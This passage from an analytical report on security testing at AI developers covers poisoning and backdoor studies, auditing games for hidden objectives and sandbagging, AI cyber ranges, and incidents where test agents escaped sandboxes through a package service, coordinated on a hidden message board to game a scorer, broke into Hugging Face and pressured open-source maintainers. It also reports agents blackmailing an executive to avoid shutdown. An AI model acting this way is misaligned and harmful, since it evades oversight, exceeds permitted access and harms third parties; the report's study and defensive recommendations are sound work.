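Gelman (2025), in *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis*, found that job reviews written by language models were somewhat less varied than those written by people, and that language models were worse at recognising signs of an insider threat in the human-written ones. Job reviews are very different from logs of file copies, but the finding agrees with Kantchelian and colleagues' criticism that CERT's innocent employees are so predictable that detectors tested on them probably look better than they are.

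Using similar models for the simulated staff and the monitor can also skew the results. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote system logs in which 1 per cent of the messages showed signs of an insider. It then detected those messages better than OpenAI's GPT-4o on nearly every measure. Sonnet 3.7 may be better at detection, or it may have an advantage with text it wrote itself. A tester can guard against this by using one company's models for the staff and another's for the monitor, then swapping them.

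Of the simulated workplaces, only CERT, the oldest and least convincing, lasts long enough to include a theft as slow as that of Ding, one of the real engineers in the public cases. MOLE covers 30 workdays, so it could capture even less of such a theft than a 12-week live test could.

Ding also misled the investigator who questioned him. CERT, OrgForge-IT and the published Chimera data are fixed datasets, so researchers can't question the insiders in them and see what they do next. Simulations with live agents could include an interview, but an AI agent's response to an accusation may be weak evidence of how a frightened engineer would respond.

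All these designs also leave out harm that creates no record, such as an employee explaining a training method to a friend at a rival company. A perfect score in a simulated workplace would therefore cover only part of the risk to a developer's know-how.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using its own employees' logs, which outside researchers lack. It can run a monitor on several ordinary weeks of activity and count the alarms, which gives a false-positive rate without simulated employees. It can then plant attacks in the same logs to estimate the detection rate, as Google did. Staff should know about the monitoring, for the same legal and ethical reasons that apply to live tests.

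This method has two weaknesses. First, planted records don't affect the records around them, whereas a real theft might lead a colleague to ask why someone needed a file. Second, the ordinary weeks may include real theft. If the monitor flags it, the developer may count the alarm as false, so somebody has to investigate at least a sample of the supposed false alarms before using them to calculate a false-alarm rate.

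## Experiments in which one team tampers with a model and another investigates

Monitoring logins and file copies can catch a thief, but an employee who corrupts a model may leave nothing unusual in those records, because adding training data and starting training runs are part of the job. Unlike the disruption that ByteDance alleges against its former intern, a well-planned corruption leaves the training run working normally. The harm appears only when somebody uses the finished model, perhaps months later. Researchers have therefore tampered with models themselves to measure how little tampering is needed to corrupt a model and whether anyone can find it afterwards.

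### Why tampering need not set off an alarm

A backdoor planted through poisoned training data stays hidden until its trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong.

Ordinary security software scans for malicious code, such as that used in IBM's attacks on stored model files. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a backdoor in the weights involves no such code, because the model has learned a rule about when to misbehave. Access logs may not help either, since they would record an authorised person adding a file to a dataset.

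### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. This is the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more data, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

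The backdoor was harmless, meant only to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. A hundred poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

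For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier researchers had used a share of 0.1 per cent, which would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. At roughly four characters per token, the 250 documents come to less than two megabytes, so an alarm based on the volume of data would not detect them.

An insider might therefore need only permission to add to one approved data source, without an account on the training cluster or access to the weights. Anthropic's security standard would class such an employee as a basic insider. Requiring a second person to approve new data would help only if that person could find 250 documents among millions.

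Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Nobody appears to have published a similar test that trained a model above 13 billion parameters from scratch, so applying the figure of 250 poisoned documents to the largest commercial models is an extrapolation.

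### More harmful behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both survival and a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The table gives the share of test requests on which it did so at least once in 32 attempts:

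| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally in the user's work | Rare trigger that the attacker must plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The best-of-32 measure overstates the attack's reliability. An agent that misbehaves 8 per cent of the time on a given request has a 93 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 32 attempts. But the measure suits this attack, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

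The poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and their scores on general ability tests were within a point of clean models' scores. They would have passed a capability evaluation before release.

A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens here, far more than the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, and the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. So a small amount of poison can also plant a harmful behaviour, though less reliably than a harmless one.

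Larger models may not always be more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attempt to make models prefer one answer to another. After instruction training, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The most likely reason this trend differs from the earlier one is that the attack created a general slant with no trigger. Clean training can correct a slant that shows in ordinary answers, but it doesn't directly correct a response to a trigger that never appears in the training data. All these models are small by current standards, so neither trend is a reliable guide to the largest ones.

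### Anthropic's auditing game

In an auditing game, one team tampers with a model and other teams try to discover what is wrong with it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models, the automated graders used in RLHF, would rate highly. They first trained it on invented documents about supposed flaws in these graders, such as giving recipes higher ratings for including chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited other flaws that it had encountered only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

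Four teams investigated without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included studying the model's internal activity, provoking odd behaviour and searching the data, which still contained the invented documents. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

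The fourth team's lack of access is the obvious explanation for its failure, but only one team lacked access, so a difference in skill or luck could also explain the result. The game also doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, because the successful teams had both.

### Which kind of access helps

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, compared several kinds of access directly. In their scenario, a customer uploads data to fine-tune a company's model, and an AI agent must judge whether the result is malicious. They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models, auditing each 20 times with each set of tools. They then set the threshold so that the agent wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the harmless audits:

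| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% |
| Both, plus harmfulness tests adapted to what the data suggested | 47.7% |
| All available tools | 56.2% |

The training data helped mainly because the agent could use them to work out what to ask. One attack taught a model to answer harmful questions written in a cipher, though the model would have seemed fairly safe if questioned in plain English. The agent learned the cipher from the training examples, asked a harmful question in it and received a harmful answer.

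The exact percentages are sensitive to a single false positive. Each set of tools had 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 per cent false-positive rate means one false positive. When the threshold allowed none, detection with all the tools fell from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent. The finding that seeing the data helps is more believable than the ranking of the best tools.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, reached a similar conclusion about a more political kind of tampering. They trained models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held suitable views. The models did this in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations. Investigators using five fixed methods of questioning never exposed the loyalty unless they already knew whom it favoured, and even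 then no method succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time.

Lamerton and Roger also had a language model rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When 1/8 of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 1/32 of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the top rating was. These counts are small, but finding one poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

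Sampling would not work against the 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining study. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset held about 155 million of them, and a random sample of 100 would include a poisoned one about once in 6,000 tries. A developer would have to scan everything. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000 would produce about 15,000 false alarms and at most 250 true ones.

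A careful attacker can also teach a model something without including it in the training data, so an investigator who searches for it there will find nothing. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) poisoned less than 0.005 per cent of the training text and made models learn a secret that the text never contained.

### Weights without the data

Investigators may have to work without the data, especially if the insider has deleted it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a test for this situation from about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters and matching clean ones. The investigator has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but does not know what triggers it.

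The most successful method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments as possible triggers and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. Hughes and colleagues had put it on the list of candidates, so this shows that an investigator could recognise a trigger among many wrong guesses, but not that they would think of it themselves. Methods that searched without such a list never found the planted trigger, only other inputs that made the model misbehave. Clean models commonly have this weakness too.

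A public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street in 2026 gives a rough idea of how people perform on much larger models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm trained backdoors into three 671-billion-parameter models and gave contestants the complete weights. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that three people fully solved one model and nobody fully solved the other two. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor.

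Access to a model's weights may also be less useful than expected, at least to an automated investigator. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent look for them. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which helped it generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. These success rates are generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

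The agent also found a behaviour more easily when the model had learned it from documents describing it than from demonstrations. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the organisers had used descriptive documents too, which may have helped the successful teams.

### What signed records would add

A developer investigating its own model could have a signed history of how the model was made, which none of these experiments supplied. Whenever someone adds data, changes training code or starts a run, the system would record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, the account responsible and the time, then sign the entry so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Each checkpoint's entry would list the data, code and earlier checkpoint used to make that checkpoint. This extends Banerjee and Aarne's proposal to sign checkpoints.

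Investigators could then start by comparing the files the run used with the files reviewers approved, instead of guessing triggers. An unapproved file would be an immediate lead, and so would a missing one, because deleting a file would not delete the record of it. The developer would still need a protected copy of the data, since investigators can use a fingerprint to verify a file but not to recover its contents.

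The history would also help once investigators had found the bad behaviour. If the behaviour persists after the model first learns it, they can find the first bad checkpoint by testing one from the middle of the run, discarding half the range and repeating. With 64 checkpoints, this would take six tests. Enough poison to cause the behaviour would have gone in by that checkpoint, but the first poisoned document could have gone in much earlier, so a safe restart may need an earlier checkpoint.

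A signature proves where a file came from but doesn't show that it is harmless. If a reviewer approves a poisoned dataset, or a developer collects one from the web, every signature will still be valid. An insider might also use a colleague's account, in which case the record would identify the colleague. Signed records would be most useful against someone who replaces files after approval or tries to destroy the evidence, and least useful against someone who adds bad data through the normal process.

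### When investigators know that something is wrong

In Anthropic's 2025 game, in AuditBench and in the Jane Street contest, every model had something wrong with it. This arguably makes the task too easy, because investigators who know that a problem exists will keep looking until they find one, and never have to decide that a model is clean. Egler and colleagues included harmless models for this reason.

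Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) show in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* how much difference clean models can make. In their game at the UK AI Security Institute, the tampering team supplied five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, as a model might if someone wanted it to pass a check for dangerous abilities. The other three were clean, but the team had given two of them harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

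The investigators had the weights of five models but no training data, and could not compare a model with its original version. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. They had flagged all three clean models, and the only model they recommended for release had been tampered with. They then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, compared with the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

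Training was still the best method the investigators tried. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the full performance of both tampered models, although the investigators ran out of time to use it on one of them. Training sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement did not prove tampering. A developer that only wants to measure a model's abilities accurately could use this training without determining whether anyone had tampered with the model.

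The investigator did much better in Anthropic's next game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work and included two clean ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to judge the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

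The automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but it lost that evidence when it averaged thousands of results. A company that reads only the summary of such an audit could miss sabotage that the tool had already found.

The saboteurs had no training in hiding, and some stated their intentions in their private reasoning, so the result is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch a careless saboteur. The institute's game used decoys and concealed abilities, which is closer to what a skilled insider might attempt. But both games involved five models and one group of investigators, so neither gives a reliable detection rate.

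Even these games contain far more tampering than a developer should expect. If someone had tampered with one model in 1,000, and an investigator had a 56 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, only 5 per cent of the models the investigator flagged would have been tampered with.

The objection matters less when a developer already has reason to suspect a particular model, perhaps because an employee has reported a colleague. Investigators then start out believing that something is wrong, so an exercise without clean models is reasonable practice. For routine checks before release, the exercise should include clean models with odd but innocent behavior, and the investigators should not know how many models, if any, have been tampered with.

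A developer can also vary how much access the investigators get. It could give one team only the finished model, a second team the weights as well, a third the training data too, and a fourth all of this plus the signed history. If only the fourth team finds the tampering, the developer knows that its investigations depend on those records and that it must keep them where an insider can't delete them.

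In nearly all these experiments the organisers poisoned the training data themselves, so the results are little evidence of whether an insider could have got the poisoned data past a reviewer. To include that step, a developer could first run a live test in which an employee tries to get marked, harmless data approved. If the data get through, the developer can use them to train a small model that will never reach customers, and give it to the investigators.

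## Cyber ranges and incidents with AI agents as the attackers

People planned the attacks in the tampering experiments, but AI agents can now plan and carry out whole intrusions. Evaluators measure how far the agents get on cyber ranges, which are artificial networks for practising attacks. During several security tests in 2026, agents went on to attack real companies and people. The most serious case became an unplanned test of OpenAI's own research environment.

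### Thirty-two steps through a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attacker must steal data from a protected internal database. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts placed weaknesses in the network and arranged them in a 32-step chain. One step might be to steal a credential, and the next to use it to reach another machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and reports that the agent has a standard collection of hacking tools. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

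The agent starts inside the network without any credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This is the position of an outsider who has just gained a foothold. A departing engineer would start further ahead, with a working account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that the range has no active defenders or defensive software, and that the agent is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

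| Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (by July 2026) | Consistent success |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which does not give a count.

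Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with about 26 to 88 per cent, so the newer Mythos Preview may not have been twice as good as the first. The number of steps completed is more informative. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and the first Mythos Preview averaged 22. Since three of the latter's ten attempts reached step 32, the seven failures must have averaged about 18.

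A small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises a model's chance of finishing a long chain. If every step were equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one 96.3 per cent of the time to finish three times in ten, and 98.4 per cent of the time to finish six times in ten. Real steps aren't equally hard, and a model may stall repeatedly at the same one, but this compounding helps explain how models went from never finishing to finishing consistently within a few months.

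Once the best models consistently finish the range, it can no longer distinguish between them, so newer models need harder tests. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 per cent on the company's simulated attack scenarios, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also sets the models tasks on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, where Astra found several previously unknown flaws, but most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved.

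On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. By the model's release on 3 September, the company had placed Astra at its Critical level in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That level is for models that can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

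### What an undefended network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders, so an agent does not have to avoid detection as a real intruder would. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 steps would be 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. A model that finishes the undefended range in six of ten attempts would then finish in about one of nine. A quieter agent might do much better and a noisier one worse, but the range does not measure how noisy an agent is.

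AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is adding active defences to its ranges. The Last Ones has planted weaknesses, so a route to the end always exists. It also imitates an ordinary company, so a developer would learn from it how well an agent moves through a network, but not whether the agent could get past two-person approval for model weights or a limit on outgoing data.

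Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, has tested models against a defended network. It scored each attack from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors rather than from the model's own account. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen had deliberately given the models no supporting software. As the article's title indicates, adding cheap software erased the ranking. A developer that wants to know what an attacker could do should therefore test agents with the kind of software an attacker would add.

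### When skill is cheap

The costs AISI reports cast doubt on the assumption, made in many threat-actor profiles, that expert intruders are scarce and expensive. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. RAND's lowest tier of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could afford 11 runs, though Opus 4.6 gets only halfway on average. A run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 and got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor what people do with it.

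AISI found that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that gap held, a downloadable equivalent of the April 2026 models would have been due by about November. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump those models made, so testers should check the newest downloadable model rather than rely on the estimated date.

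Agents also make it easier to continue somebody else's attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model using another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore make the next attack easier.

The profile based on Ding and Li describes an engineer who is an expert in AI but has only ordinary skill at breaking into systems. This engineer probably couldn't have taken over an administrator's account alone. A capable agent may make that possible, in which case the developer should test that route as seriously as the simpler one of asking a colleague for approval. The row on skill should describe what the attacker can do with the best agent they could realistically obtain. The rest of the profile changes less, because an agent doesn't give an outsider an employee's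 account or make a nervous engineer willing to risk prison.

### Agents that turn on an invented employer

These tests measure what agents can do when told to attack. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examined whether agents would harm an employer without being told to. The researchers put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email.

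In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In another scenario, closer to an AI developer's concerns, the agent could leak confidential designs to a competitor. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the misbehaviour but did not eliminate it.

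The scenarios are very artificial. The researchers put a threat and a damaging secret side by side in a small set of messages and left the agent few other ways to protect its goal. A real inbox would contain thousands of irrelevant emails, and a real agent could usually raise an objection with someone. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often a deployed agent would blackmail someone.

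The artificiality could also bias the results the other way. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was in a test. Models may behave better when they suspect a test. But a model might also call the scenario a test because it has already decided not to blackmail, and the comparison does not establish whether the suspicion or the decision came first.

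OpenAI has since built a test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, points to outside evaluations described in Astra's system card. In these, Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software.

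In the system card's simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra still received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that an absence of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. None of these tests covers an agent instructed to do harm, like the agents in MOLE, the simulated AI lab.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

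In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access but could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. Agents used that service to leave one another notes. They also found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to reach the internet.

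Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI traces the warning signs back to training runs in the spring:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | No response reported |
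| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw notes and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the package service | An alert went off the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
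| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response reported |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and informed the company |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from control of one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

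*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how so many agents came to work together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

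Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and the incident shows little about whether they could have stolen model weights if they had tried.

The outside investigation has limits. The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that were too long for people. Some activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response, so the dates in the table's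 OpenAI entries come from the company's account.

### What the unplanned test revealed about the defenders

Hugging Face found the intrusion within five days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring uses language models to sort security signals, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The attack had spread over a weekend, so one of the company's fixes was to ensure that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day.

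OpenAI had much longer, with 55 days between 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet through the package service, and 20 July, when the company realised what they had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

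The alert of 27 June is the most instructive part for anyone who runs simulations. The alarm worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. That probably made it less worrying to them, because hostile behaviour is expected in a hacking test. An authorised exercise can therefore make an unauthorised attack look like part of the test. A human red team would have had a list of permitted targets, and a defender could have asked the control team whether the package service was on it.

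The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring software. A tabletop exercise could not have measured that delay, and few companies would have let a live red team go that far.

OpenAI then removed the package service from its research environment and required agents' code to run in stronger sandboxes. Two independent layers now restrict network access for high-risk work, which addresses the problem of layered defences sharing a weakness. A compromised sandbox shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also encrypts checkpoints and requires an alignment test before internal use. It is working towards having its own AI agents continuously attack its research systems, alongside the search for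 flaws in its Defense Factory.

OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The page also wouldn't have helped if the person who answered it had decided, as in June, that the test could continue. The monitor may matter less than a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

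### Insiders or genies?

Apollo Research's definition of insider risk, authorised access plus harmful action, fits OpenAI's agents quite well. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the package service, and they used it for their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Apollo Research wants insider rules to cover AI agents because companies already know how to limit insiders' access, log their actions and withdraw their permissions.

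Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior". A genie in a story grants the wish, but in a way the wisher never wanted. I think this term describes the motive better. Insider programmes look for debts, grievances and contacts with competitors, none of which would have identified an agent that was trying too hard to pass a test.

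Task difficulty would have been a better warning sign. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join.

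But the comparison with a genie can make the agents sound too innocent. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. "Insider" also stops fitting once the agents leave the company, since at Hugging Face they were outsiders with stolen credentials. A threat-actor profile can record these facts without settling on a word:

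| Part of the profile | Departing engineer | OpenAI's test agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take know-how to a new employer | Get a passing score, by cheating if necessary |
| Resources | Spare time | About 1,200 agents in contact with one another |
| Skill | Expert in AI, ordinary as an intruder | Able to find and exploit unknown flaws |
| Starting access | Valid account, colleagues' trust | A sandbox and a shared credential for one service |
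| Restraint | Prosecution, a ruined career | Training, instructions and technical limits |

The last row can change quickly. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Agents with and without these safeguards are therefore different attackers, and a developer needs to test both because its researchers often work with models that lack the safeguards.

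The row on resources also matters for test design. A developer that tests one agent at a time can't discover that agents will cooperate, because the agent has no other agents to find.

### A range with a real internet connection

AISI had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, and had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online and later agents found and used them.

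In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it also had not told the agent to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed.

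The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. Detection took up to three days because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

OpenAI disclosed two more incidents on the same day that AISI published its account. In one of them, a model broke into a real website. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) counted at least four such disclosures in a month from tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The organisations set up their tests differently, so one team's carelessness can't explain all the incidents.

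### Safety rules for simulations

The first requirement is isolation that somebody has tried to break. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but the agents reached the internet through a service that had access. Before a test, the organisers should list everything the agent can reach, including suppliers of software packages, and then attack the boundary themselves. AISI has done something similar with a staging copy of its research platform, where AI models found real configuration mistakes. The exercises that people put more effort into gave clearer results. Systems change, so the organisers need to repeat the check before each major test.

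Isolating a range from the internet makes it less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. Organisers can load common tools in advance and provide stored copies of web pages, though an agent may still do worse than with a live connection. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. A developer that decides it needs a live connection should at least restrict it to approved addresses and tell the agent which people and systems are out of bounds.

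Someone also has to supervise the run live, with written criteria for when an agent has left the exercise. Contact with an unlisted machine or with another supposedly isolated agent should count as leaving, even if the agent is only doing what a hacker would do. Organisers should also limit how long an agent may keep trying, since they can't always tell in advance that a task is impossible.

The supervisor needs a stop switch that the agents can't reach and that ends every related run at once. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July and had blocked new runs by the next day. It reported that the research models were shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A drill would have exposed that gap beforehand. Speed also matters. On 19 July the agents were reading stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. If everyone had met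 OpenAI's new targets of 30 minutes to notify staff and 30 minutes to decide, the run would have ended before then.

Each run should have its own credentials, which work only for that run and expire when it ends. OpenAI's agents shared a credential, which let them use the package service as a meeting place. Organisers should also rebuild the environment from a clean copy between runs. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind, much as AISI's later agents reused accounts. But limits on issued credentials can't prevent agents from finding other people's. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and only the network boundary could have stopped the agents from using them.

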